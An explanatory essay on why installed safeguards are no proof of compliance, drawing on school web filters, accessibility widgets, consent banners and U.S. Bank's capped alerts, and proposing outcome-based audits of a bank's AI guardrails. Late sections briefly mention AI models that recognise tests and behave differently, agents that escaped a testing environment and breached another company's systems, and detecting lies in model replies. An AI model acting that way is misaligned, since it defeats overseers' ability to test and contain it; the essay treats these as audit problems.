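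At least once, auditors tried to judge whether filters worked. *How will you be audited for CIPA compliance next year?*, a commentary from around 2009 by Funds For Learning, a consultancy that helps schools with E-rate, describes auditors who routinely requested purchase orders and licences, and often logs of filtered activity. Some found times in the logs when students had reached inappropriate content, and drafted findings that the filter didn't comply because it hadn't worked 100% of the time. The consultancy "educated" them about filtering, and the findings never reached USAC.

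The consultancy was right that a single failure proves little, since every filter misses some material. But the auditors had evidence of how the filter had performed, and nobody had told them what level of performance was acceptable, so they judged compliance by whether a filter was installed.

The same commentary mentions that a nonprofit, i-SAFE, was promoting a certificate to help schools document compliance with new internet safety rules before the FCC had issued guidance on them.

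### Filters at three settings

In 2001 the FCC said its rulemaking was not the place to decide whether filters were fully effective. Congress had told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study that question by inviting public comments. NTIA's *Study of Technology Protection Measures in Section 1703* (2003) is therefore based on 42 comments, not on tests of its own. The filter vendor N2H2 and others pointed NTIA to a compilation of 26 laboratory tests. Nineteen found filters effective, four had mixed results, and three found them ineffective. A rating of "effective" doesn't show how much a filter missed or wrongly blocked.

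NTIA concluded that the available technology had "the capacity to meet most, if not all" of schools' needs. That conclusion is about what filters could do if used well, so it could be true even if many schools used theirs badly. NTIA did recommend that vendors offer schools training.

Better evidence had come out the year before in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues. They imitated a teenager searching the web, running 24 searches on health and six for pornography, and classified the results by hand into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They then tested seven filters, six of them common in schools and libraries, each at two or three levels of strictness.

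| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Pornographic sites missed | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 13% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 9% | 24% |

Out of 1,000 pornographic sites and 1,000 health sites, a school that moves from the moderate setting to the strictest blocks 10 more pornographic sites and 190 more health sites. Its students gain barely noticeable protection and lose almost a quarter of the health information they might look for. A school that moves from moderate to least restrictive lets through 30 more pornographic sites and unblocks 36 health sites, so the benefit and harm are much more evenly balanced.

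The products hardly differed. At the least restrictive setting, the best filter blocked 0.6% of health sites and the worst 2.3%. Richardson and colleagues concluded that the setting mattered more than the product, but the CIPA certificate doesn't include the setting. Some searches also had block rates well above the average. Even at the least restrictive setting, filters blocked about 10% of the health sites returned by some searches related to sex or homosexuality, such as "condoms" or "gay".

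These results are for individual websites in 2002 and can't show what any student actually saw. But they are the sort of figures the FCC had decided not to ask for, and they proved useful to organizations that used filters. Resnick later submitted the study to a federal court to support a Washington State library district defending its filtering policy. The Kaiser Family Foundation (KFF), which employed one of the study's co-authors, published a summary while the Supreme Court was considering whether CIPA was constitutional. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) says that filters can block pornography without seriously impeding health research if schools avoid the strictest settings.

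After an eight-day trial, a lower court struck down the filter rules for libraries. Government witnesses had put the rate of wrongful blocking at 6% to 15% for the products they examined. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2003, and four of the justices stressed how easily library patrons could have a filter switched off. Schools' experience suggests that this isn't always easy. According to NTIA, members of a school technology association reported that a request to override a filter could take less than five minutes or as long as a week, and that some institutions had no procedure for it.

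### Whether filters protect teenagers

A filter that blocks 90% of pornographic sites in a test could still make little difference to what teenagers see, because they also have friends, phones and other networks. Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute looked for such a difference in homes, where parents choose whether to use a filter.

Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents*, used interviews with 515 British children aged 12 to 15 and their parents. Children in homes with filters were no less likely to report bad experiences online than children in homes without them, and knowing how to get around a filter didn't explain the result.

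This is weaker evidence against filters than it sounds. The bad experiences included somebody impersonating the child or using their password, which a web filter isn't built to stop. Only 2% of the children, about ten, reported seeing something sexual that made them uncomfortable, and that is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Their second paper fits the purpose of filters better. Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, first analysed data from 2010 on 13,176 pairs of parents and children, mostly in the EU. About 23% of children in homes without a filter had seen some kind of sexual material online in the past year, compared with 16% in homes with one. They turned this difference into the number of homes that would need a filter for one more child to avoid such material:

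homes needed = 1 / (risk without a filter − risk with a filter) = 1 / (0.232 − 0.165) ≈ 15

For particular kinds of material, the number ranged from 17 homes for nudity to 77 for violent pornography. Przybylski and Nash had decided that a number above 10 meant the benefit was too small to matter in practice. That threshold is a judgement, and a parent who pays nothing for the filter might be happy with one chance in 15.

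They then registered a plan in advance and surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents. This time they found no protective effect. In homes with filters, 14% of the teenagers had seen violent pornography in the past six months, compared with 7% in homes without them.

It seems unlikely that filters drive teenagers to violent pornography. Some parents probably installed one after discovering what their child was watching, which would make filters look useless or harmful even if they helped. Careful parents may also be more likely both to install filters and to supervise their children in other ways, which would make filters look more effective than they are. Only an experiment that assigned filters at random could separate these effects, and Przybylski and Nash called for one. Studies of homes also provide little evidence about filters on school computers, which CIPA is about.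 Still, it is striking how little anyone knew about the benefits after almost every American school had been required to have a filter for nearly two decades.

### The categories behind the filter

The drawbacks are easier to see. For *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), The Markup asked 26 school districts for records of what their filters blocked. Ten refused, almost all citing cybersecurity. The filters in the other 16 had logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month, including blocks of single page elements such as advertisements.

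Hardly any of this had to do with CIPA's purpose. In the 13 districts that shared the categories, games and social media were at the top, and neither pornography nor nudity was among the ten most blocked categories in any district. This doesn't show that the filters failed to stop pornography, since students may rarely try to open it at school.

Vendors sort websites into categories, and a district picks the categories to block, often without knowing which sites they contain, because vendors treat the lists as proprietary. One popular filter, Securly, has a category called "sexual content" that covers sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy but excludes pornography. An administrator who wanted to comply with CIPA could easily block it by mistake. The Rockwood district in Missouri used a different filter with a "human sexuality" category and blocked middle schoolers from the Trevor Project, which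 works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people.

When Rockwood's filter blocks a page, the student sees a message that the site doesn't comply with the filtering requirements of CIPA or the district. CIPA concerns images and doesn't require blocking a suicide prevention site or an essay on the *Odyssey*, which the same district's filter kept from another student. To the student, though, the law appears to prohibit whatever the vendor's categories and the district's settings block. This resembles legal endogeneity, except that no judge was involved.

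The Markup's *Online Censorship in Schools Is More Pervasive Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) reports that about 70% of both teachers and students said filters get in the way of assignments. But in 10 of the 16 districts, students had no way to appeal a block, and in three more they had to go through a teacher. The FCC can withhold money from a school that doesn't filter, but CIPA sets no penalty for filtering too much. A technology officer who wants to avoid trouble therefore has good reason to block more.

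The chief technology officer of Manatee County's schools in Florida, who remembers the early filters as "terrible", told The Markup that the main ones now categorize the web well and that few teachers ask for changes. But when a court did examine what a filter blocked, the school district lost. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued Camdenton, another Missouri district, because its filter blocked sites that supported LGBTQ+ people and allowed sites that opposed them.

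### The widget that promised too much

Accessibility widgets have done worse with officials. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bans businesses that serve the public from discriminating against disabled people, but sets no technical standard for their websites. Lawyers and courts usually use the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, detailed criteria from the body that develops web standards.

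Meeting the guidelines can mean rebuilding much of a site. A widget seems easier because the owner only has to paste in some code. The software tries to repair each page as it loads, for example by adding picture descriptions for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It can easily detect that a description is missing, but it is worse at judging whether "woman with bag" is good enough on a page that sells the bag.

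In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a settlement in which accessiBe, one of the best-known vendors, agreed to pay $1 million. The FTC alleged that accessiBe had falsely claimed its product could make any website comply with the guidelines, when the product left basic parts like menus, headings, tables and images inaccessible. It also accused the company of presenting reviews as independent when the reviewers had ties to the company. The order, which became final that April, bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated tools can make a site comply unless it has evidence.

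The FTC's case was about advertising and did not decide whether any of accessiBe's customers had broken disability law, so the order neither punishes nor protects shops that relied on the widget. Disabled people could already sue those shops directly, and having a widget doesn't prevent that. In 2021, the payroll company ADP settled a case with an organization for blind people and agreed that widgets like accessiBe's would not be enough to make ADP's products accessible.

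Users also tend to rate accessibility widgets poorly. In a 2021 survey by WebAIM, an accessibility organization at Utah State University, 67% of respondents rated them not very or not at all effective, as did 72% of respondents with disabilities. Most respondents work in accessibility and some compete with widgets for business, but this is less likely to explain the ratings from disabled users.

Guardrail vendors can learn from the wording that got accessiBe into trouble. The company said its product "makes any website compliant", which promises a result that someone can test on a customer's site. F5 promises much less when it says its guardrails "align with" the AI Act, and its claim would be harder to prove false.

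### Settings that decide whether consent is real

European law requires websites to get consent before they track visitors for advertising. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given and unambiguous, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Many sites ask for consent through banners bought from specialized vendors, and adjust the buttons, wording and defaults through settings, much as a bank adjusts an AI guardrail.

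*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent banners from the five most popular vendors on 680 of Britain's 10,000 most visited websites. It checked whether visitors had to take a clear action to consent, whether refusing everything was as easy as accepting everything, and whether optional boxes started out unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three checks. Half of the 680 sites had no button for refusing everything.

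These details affect what people choose. In an experiment with 40 participants, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the refusal button from the first page raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. A site that earns money from tracking has a reason to pick the illegal setting, and most of the vendors' customers could pick it. All 680 sites could still say they had a consent banner from a leading vendor.

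A banner may also record a choice that the visitor did not make. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, examined the consent signal that banners send to advertisers. They found 141 websites that recorded consent before the visitor made a choice, and 27 that recorded consent after the visitor explicitly refused. A regulator who checked only the buttons on those 27 sites would have seen what looked like a working choice.

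Regulators have since acted on the part of consent banners that users see. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because users could accept tracking with one click but needed several to refuse it. In November 2023 the British data protection authority, the ICO, warned 53 of the UK's 100 most visited websites that they had to give people a fair choice. By the end of January 2024, 38 had changed their banners.

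Those 38 changes took about two months, and each company probably had to do little more than change a setting. The rule had been in force for over five years, but the companies made the changes only after an official visited their websites, counted the clicks and set a deadline.

Enforcement can also reach the organizations that write standards. In 2022, the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe, an advertising industry body, €250,000 over the framework that many consent banners use to pass on visitors' choices. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that such a body can share legal responsibility for the data. An organization that writes a bad practice into a guardrail standard could conceivably face similar liability, but only where the law gives it a comparable role.

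### A short list with fewer claims

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government launched in 2014, is the best evidence that a checklist can do some good. Its five controls are firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on who has access to what, and malware protection. For the basic certificate, an organization answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organization's computers.

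The British government reports that organizations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. At that rate, if 125 in every 10,000 other organizations make a claim in a year, 10 in every 10,000 certified ones do.

Some of this difference must come from who applies. A firm that bothers to get certified probably has someone who cares about security, and would have fewer incidents even without the certificate. Suppose uncertified firms would make k times as many claims as certified ones even if both had the same controls. Then the reduction that the controls themselves explain is

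1 − 0.08 × k

If k is 1, the controls account for the whole 92% reduction in claims. If k is 3, they still cut claims by 76%, and if it is 5, by 60%. They would have no effect only if k were 12.5. Carefulness alone probably doesn't make firms 12 times safer, so the controls probably do help, but 92% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

Certified firms may also be less likely to file an insurance claim after an attack. Smaller British organizations can get some cyber insurance with the certificate, and a firm that never shopped for a policy may forget it has one.

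Laboratory evidence isn't skewed by which firms choose to apply for certification. *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such et al., 2019) tested whether the scheme's controls would stop attackers from exploiting 200 known vulnerabilities over the internet in typical small firms. The controls fully or partly countered nearly all of them. This result assumes that the firm has the controls working, which the basic questionnaire can't guarantee. A useful next study would compare claims from firms that certified voluntarily with claims from firms that certified only to win a government contract, since the second group had less choice.

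The list also helps because most of its items describe the state of a computer rather than the purchase of a product. For instance, it requires organizations to install important security updates within 14 days. An assessor can scan a laptop to see whether it has last month's updates, and owning update software doesn't excuse missing ones. A matching rule for guardrails might require a bank to fix any serious gap within 14 days of finding it, while a rule that only required the bank to have an input filter would be closer to the CIPA certificate.

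### Who could see the failure

The FCC did not base its acceptance of web filters on how well they worked. The filters of 2002 performed respectably at a mild setting, but the FCC had settled on its certificate the year before Richardson and colleagues published their results. It would also have accepted the same certificate from a school that used the strictest setting.

The products' receptions have more to do with who notices a failure and what that person can do about it. A blind customer who can't get through a checkout knows immediately that the widget hasn't worked, and can sue. Anyone can open a website and look for the button that refuses tracking. A school's filter, though, runs on a private network with a secret list of sites. Overblocking mostly affects children, who can't easily appeal, and a parent is unlikely to hear about a pornographic page that got through.

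Outsiders also need a standard to compare the product with, preferably one the vendor didn't write. The accessibility guidelines and the GDPR's conditions for consent are both standards of this kind. CIPA relies on legal terms such as "harmful to minors", which the FCC declined to put into plain language. The trial court found that vendors' definitions of pornography didn't match the legal ones. A tester could therefore measure how well a filter blocked what its vendor called pornography, but not how well it enforced CIPA.

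A visible control does not necessarily work. The 27 websites that recorded consent after a refusal let visitors refuse, but researchers had to read the stored signal to discover that refusing had no effect on it. The industrial facilities that Short and Toffel studied kept their promises more often when they expected inspections, and companies may likewise be more likely to maintain controls that only an inspector can see if they expect to be inspected.

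A bank's public chatbot is easier to test from outside than a school's filter. A journalist, a consumer group or a regulator can open an account and ask it for unlawful investment advice in Polish, though they would need patience or the bank's permission to send enough messages to estimate reliably how often the guardrail misses such requests. They also couldn't tell whether a refusal came from the guardrail or the language model. Outsiders can't run this test on an assistant that only the bank's staff use, perhaps to decide which borrowers to call. Its guardrail is in much the same position as the filter at Rockwood, and people affected by its failures may never learn that the bank used one.

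## Audit tests that measure harm instead of checking features

An auditor with access to the bank's systems can learn much more than a journalist with an account, including what the guardrail let through in real conversations and what the assistant would have done without it. To find this out, the auditor needs outcome tests, which measure harm or error in a system's behaviour rather than check whether a control exists.

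### The settings and their history

Auditors need to read a guardrail's settings to know which system their outcome tests measured. They need a record of every change and direct access to the live configuration, since a screenshot shows only what someone chose to capture. With both, they could discover that someone left a filter in detect mode for three months, or that a programmer's requests used a different guardrail from the one in the compliance file.

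A bank could pass this check by tightening its settings a week before the audit and loosening them afterwards. A dated history of the settings exposes that, as long as nobody can edit it undetected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological record that reveals tampering and links each technical change to whoever approved it. In one of its scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later tell the customer was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which model version was live that day, what its settings were, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many organizations, that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads.

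Ordinary logs may not be good enough for an audit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that logs exist mainly to help developers fix faults, and nothing guarantees that they are complete or unaltered. Labeling a log "compliance" doesn't change this. An auditor can check completeness by picking 50 conversations at random and asking the bank for the guardrail settings and verdict that applied to each.

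### A random sample of what got through

A dashboard can't count misses, so somebody has to read messages that the guardrail passed. Under Setting A in the earlier example, the guardrail passes 989,110 of the bank's million messages, and 100 of those are harmful. If p is the share of harmful messages among those that passed, the chance that a random sample of n messages contains none of them is

P(none) = (1 − p)^n

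Here p is 100 / 989,110, or about 0.0001. With a sample of 1,000, the chance of finding nothing is about 90%. To have a chance c of finding at least one harmful message, the auditor needs a sample of

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance, n is about 29,600. (The formula treats every draw as independent. An auditor who never draws the same message twice needs slightly fewer, about 29,200.)

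| Messages read | Chance of finding no misses | Misses that could remain after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | Up to about 2,960 |
| 3,000 | 74% | Up to about 990 |
| 10,000 | 36% | Up to about 300 |
| 29,600 | 5% | Up to about 100 |

The last column gives the largest number of misses there could be, at 95% confidence, when the sample contains none. If the bank reads 1,000 conversations and finds no problems, there could still be as many as 2,960 misses. The guardrail caught 900 harmful messages, so its miss rate could be as high as 77%.

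Finding one miss is also much easier than estimating how many there are. A sample of 29,600 would contain about three misses on average, and finding three would be consistent with a total of anywhere from about 20 to 290.

The bank can make the result look better by leaving difficult conversations out of the pool, such as those in a language it knows its filter handles badly. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the full list of messages and check that the number of messages roughly matches the usage on the vendor's invoice.

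### Reading more just below the threshold

The harmful messages a filter fails to block usually aren't spread evenly among the messages it allows. A filter may give a harmful message a score slightly too low to block it, so the messages just below the threshold are a good place to look for misses.

Suppose 20,000 of the messages that passed are in a band just below the threshold, and that band contains 80 of the 100 misses. The auditor reads 2,000 messages from the band and 1,000 from the other 969,110. The chance of finding no misses in the band is about 0.02%, compared with 74% for a simple random sample of 3,000 from all the messages that passed.

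Because the auditor read a much larger share of the band than of the rest, the results need weights. For each group, the calculation is

estimated misses = (messages in the group / messages read from the group) × misses found

and the total is the sum over the groups. A typical result would be eight misses in the band and none elsewhere, which gives 10 × 8 + 969 × 0 = 80. An auditor who forgot the weights would see eight misses in 3,000 messages, apply that rate to all 989,110, and report about 2,640.

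The estimate of zero for the second group is very uncertain. Finding one miss there would have added 969 to the total, and finding none in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with up to about 2,900 misses. The auditor should report the two groups separately and shouldn't skip the second, because some of the worst failures score far from the threshold. A filter that doesn't work in Tamil may give a harmful Tamil message a score near zero, so it makes sense to treat each language as its own group and sample more heavily from the less common ones.

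Some products don't show scores. For these, the auditor can run stored messages through a stricter setting. The band is then the messages that the stricter setting blocks but the live setting passed. This doesn't work if the bank already uses the strictest setting.

### U.S. Bank and the alerts it didn't investigate

American banks have used this method on payments for years. They must watch for money laundering and file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), U.S. Bank had used SearchSpace, a commercially available product, to monitor transactions since 2004.

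The bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month instead of investigating everything above a certain level of risk, and it capped alerts from the six busiest of its 22 detection rules. The caps let it employ fewer investigators. In 2012 it had about 30, for a bank with over $340 billion in assets.

From 2007, bank staff investigated samples of alerts from just below the cutoff. In November 2011, they concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described the results as regularly above 25% and as high as 80%. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

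The 50% rate came from alerts just below the threshold and doesn't apply to everything the bank ignored. When the bank later re-examined several six-month periods, it generated about 24,000 new alerts and filed 2,121 late reports, equal to about 9% of those alerts. The reports covered more than $700 million in transactions. The comparison is rough because the review also covered gaps other than the caps, but it illustrates why auditors shouldn't assume a rate found just below the threshold holds further down.

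Reading the settings might not have exposed the problem. In 2013, after a new compliance officer ordered an end to one of the fixed limits, staff replaced it with score thresholds chosen to produce roughly the same 500 alerts a month.

The bank's validation of the software was also a formality. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its main regulator, told the bank in 2008 that the software lacked proper validation and recommended an independent validation in 2010. FinCEN reports that the software's manager kept writing the reviews himself, and a colleague signed them after reading his documentation. The manager told the colleague that outside validation would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that "you are sufficient" until regulators forced the bank to get it.

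In February 2018, the bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million to settle criminal charges, including a $75 million OCC (2018) penalty. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million, but the bank had to pay only $70 million of that on top of the criminal settlement. U.S. Bancorp (2018) put the total for all the agencies at $613 million. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

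SearchSpace was running the whole time, so the authorities didn't accept an installed product as compliance. But the case also gives firms an incentive not to test their systems. Much of the evidence came from the bank's own tests, and if the bank had never sampled below the threshold, FinCEN would have had no 50% figure to quote. Making the tests compulsory removes that incentive.

### New York's rule and a new federal proposal

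New York's Part 504 rule, which took effect on January 1, 2017, makes testing of transaction monitoring compulsory for state-chartered banks, money transmitters and some other firms. According to the rule's text on Justia, a legal information site, these firms must document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them, test their monitoring before and after putting it in place, keep analysing whether the thresholds still make sense, and control and audit changes. A regulator could apply almost all of this to AI guardrails by replacing "transactions" with "messages".

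The New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* doesn't set a maximum miss rate, and it became weaker during drafting. The proposed version banned firms from changing their monitoring on the grounds that they lacked the staff to review the alerts, a practice close to what U.S. Bank did. The final version dropped the ban. Instead, a firm that finds that part of its monitoring needs material improvement must document the problem and its plan for fixing it, and keep the document ready for inspectors.

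This is weaker than a ban but still useful, because a firm that has described a gap in writing will struggle to explain why it did nothing. The final rule also requires the board or a senior officer to state each year that the firm complies, but it omits the proposal's criminal penalties for compliance officers who file false certifications.

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging anti-money-laundering programmes by their effectiveness instead of "mere technical compliance". But once a bank has properly established a programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), published in late October, describes a matching Federal Reserve proposal that would focus on "significant or systemic" failures. Years of capped alerts would presumably qualify, but a moderate gap that a bank found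 by sampling and did not fix might not. If a programme can count as "properly established" just by having the required parts, without evidence that the monitoring works, FinCEN's proposal would protect some of the symbolic programmes it is meant to discourage.

### Private test sets

Sampling real traffic is a slow way to learn about rare harms. An auditor can instead write a test set of harmful messages, so the right answers are known in advance. If a guardrail misses 30 of 300 harmful test messages, its miss rate on messages of that kind is about 10%, and plausibly between 7% and 14%. The auditor can include messages in Polish or about insider trading even if few customers have sent any yet. The set also needs harmless messages that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

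The test requires only permission to send enough messages, but a vendor or bank that knows the questions can prepare for them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that developers who know about a test can change a system's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. China's providers even write their own questions. An auditor should therefore keep the questions private and regularly replace some of them, since running a test on somebody else's system can reveal its questions.

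Replacing questions makes test results harder to compare over time. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 14% after a renewal, the guardrail may have become worse or the new questions may be harder. Auditors can distinguish between these explanations by running the old and new questions on the same version of the guardrail.

The set also covers only the harms its author thought of, which may not include the evening conversations about borrowing.

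### The same requests with the guardrail on and off

The auditor sends the same 1,000 requests for unlawful investment advice to the assistant and to a copy with the guardrail switched off, because the model would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. If the assistant gives 80 harmful answers without the guardrail and 20 with it, the guardrail prevented 60 harmful answers, even if it blocked 900 requests. Sending ordinary requests to both versions also shows how much useful help the guardrail blocks. The auditor should repeat each request because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

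This needs more than an ordinary user account. Casper and colleagues note that someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes the ability to switch safety filters on and off in even the least demanding of its four levels of audit. The proposal concerns developers of the most advanced models, but a bank can easily give an auditor the same ability on a test copy of its system.

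The bank could cheat by giving the auditor a copy whose model has weaker instructions than the live model, which would make the guardrail look more valuable. Comparing the two configurations should catch this.

A bank can responsibly add a new safeguard gradually, though switching off an existing one for real customers would usually be irresponsible. If the bank wants to limit how often its assistant brings up loans, it could introduce the limit for a randomly chosen half of its customers, then compare how much each half borrowed and how many payments they missed over the next six months. This would measure harm to customers directly, including any damage from the evening conversations. The test requires many customers and a long time, so it suits a large bank better than a credit union.

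### From a complaint back to the conversation

Complaints are useful because they start with a harm that somebody noticed. The auditor takes a customer's complaint, finds the conversation, and works out which model, settings and guardrail were in use and what result each filter returned. The cause may be a message that a filter missed, a filter that was off, or a harm that no filter covers. This works only if the bank kept the conversation, and Bedrock doesn't store conversations by default.

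Such reports can go uninvestigated, as they did at U.S. Bank. Its branches let non-customers send money through a large transfer company, and the bank's monitoring software didn't cover those transfers. Employees referred suspicious ones to the compliance department, but the anti-money-laundering team didn't investigate the referrals until June 2013. A consultant later tested a sample and concluded that, because of this neglect, the bank had failed to file about 77 suspicious activity reports between June 2009 and December 2011.

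A bank can keep complaints out of its official complaints file by recording them as "feedback" or refunding customers without asking what went wrong. An auditor should therefore also look for complaints in refunds, call-centre notes and referrals from staff. Even then, the number of complaints is a poor estimate of harm because many customers never complain. The auditor could reach some of these customers by phoning a random sample of people who used the assistant.

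Once the auditor knows what a failure looks like, software can search the other conversations for similar failures. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a standard procedure for analysing large volumes of AI logs, with code and warnings about common mistakes. The procedure is meant for researchers, but a bank could adapt it.

### Retesting after a change

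A test result describes the system on the day of the test. The bank may change the model or a threshold a week later, or the vendor may update the guardrail. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that tests before launch give only a narrow view, because a live system interacts with changing data, users and other software. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

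Old conversations can't fully replace new tests. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains that when a new system behaves very differently from the one that produced the logs, estimates based on those logs can be arbitrarily uncertain. It proposes adding a few carefully chosen tests to reduce the uncertainty at a lower cost than deploying the system to see what happens. At the bank, a new model might steer conversations towards topics the old one never raised, and the old logs wouldn't show how the guardrail handles them.

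A modest automatic test catches many problems. If the bank tests the guardrail on 300 harmful messages every night and an update raises the miss rate from 10% to 20%, misses will rise from about 30 to about 60, which is too large an increase to be chance. The bank can avoid a full retest by calling every change minor. An agreed list of triggers for a full retest, including vendor updates and any failure of the nightly test, makes that harder.

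### How much access an auditor needs

In early 2024, the debate was mostly about seeing inside models. Casper and colleagues distinguished three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, white-box access covers a model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers information such as documentation, data and deployment details. They argued that the last two allow much closer scrutiny. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs and stresses its advantages, including lower risks for the company. These positions can both be right because the minimum access may not be sufficient.

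In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the networks' size, how much of a model's interior the networks could access and how many queries they could make.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap in a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditing network |
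| Detect whether a developer has swapped a model's real response for another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's interior |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | 4 large language models | The first step into the interior, with modest gains from more queries and a larger network |

More of one resource could sometimes make up for less of another. This helps audits of deployers, because a bank that rents its model can't show an auditor the model's interior but can allow plenty of queries to look for unequal treatment. But as the second task shows, extra queries are a poor substitute for seeing inside the model when an auditor doubts that its answers are genuine. The first two tasks used small, artificial models, and none of the tasks involved a guardrail, so the results can help plan an audit but can't set the number of queries a bank should allow.

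Outside-the-box access probably matters most for auditing guardrails, meaning access to the settings, the scores given to messages that passed, the stored conversations and the complaints. Some of these belong to the vendor, so a bank that wants a proper audit should ask for them in its contract.

Companies can still restrict an audit severely. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A bank's auditor limited to six days and seven questions would have to leave out most of the tests described here.

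### Cost

Reading 29,600 messages at a minute each takes 493 hours. The weighted sample of 3,000 takes 50 hours, which is affordable for a bank, and the nightly test costs little to run once it is written. Full audits of leading AI developers cost much more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", $300,000 to $600,000 for their lowest level of audit and $1 million or more for the next.

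Failures that a bank doesn't find harm its customers, which is a better reason for testing than the risk of a penalty. U.S. Bank saved "tens of thousands" on validation and paid $613 million, but most firms that skip a test never pay a penalty.

Small deployers have a stronger objection, because a credit union with 30 employees can't spare 50 hours every quarter. But if many credit unions used the same product with the same settings, one shared test could measure the miss rate for all of them. Each would still have to follow up its own complaints and check that its settings match those tested.

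### Private conversations

Storing a bank assistant's conversations for auditors creates a new risk, because customers tell the assistant about debts, illnesses and divorces. Opponents raised a similar objection when the FCC considered making schools report how well their web filters worked.

Random sampling helps, because 29,600 messages are only 3% of those that passed. The bank could choose 3% at random as messages arrive and store only those for the audit. To look for harm that builds up, it could instead keep whole conversations from a small random group of customers. It would also need to hold other conversations for perhaps 90 days to investigate complaints.

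Masking names and card numbers protects customers but can also hide the leak an auditor is looking for, so someone needs access to a few unmasked messages. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarize what the team can't see. A summary may omit the important sentence, so it suits background documents better than the sampled conversations.

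### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Reviewers will disagree about some messages, as the people who checked BabelSafe's labels did. They should agree on written definitions before they start, and two of them should judge each doubtful message separately. If they agree on eight misses in the band below the threshold and disagree about six more, the estimate for that band is between 80 and 140 misses. Reporting that range is more honest than letting the bank choose a definition after seeing the results.

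A reviewer's mistakes matter more when harm is rare. Suppose a reviewer wrongly labels one harmless message in 1,000 as harmful. A sample of 29,600 would then yield about 30 false alarms and only about three real cases, so a second person needs to check every message labeled harmful.

Money laundering has the same difficulty. A suspicious activity report records an investigator's judgement and doesn't prove a crime, so U.S. Bank's 50% measured how often its own staff thought a report was necessary. The figure was still damning, because the bank was ignoring transactions that failed its own standard. A bank's guardrail could similarly be judged by how often it passes messages that the bank's own policy prohibits, while regulators and customers argue about whether the policy is strict enough.

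### Systems that behave differently when tested

Goyal and colleagues note that models are becoming "eval-aware", meaning they can recognize a test and may behave differently as a result. A simple filter that scores messages is unlikely to do this, but the language model beneath it might. People at the bank may also recognize an auditor's account and give it stricter settings. Black-box results are therefore less dependable than *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* suggests when it calls them "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice.

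Auditors can make a test harder to recognize by sending it through ordinary accounts, at ordinary times, and wording it as a real customer would. They can also check the logs to see whether the test messages went through the same model and guardrail as customers' messages.

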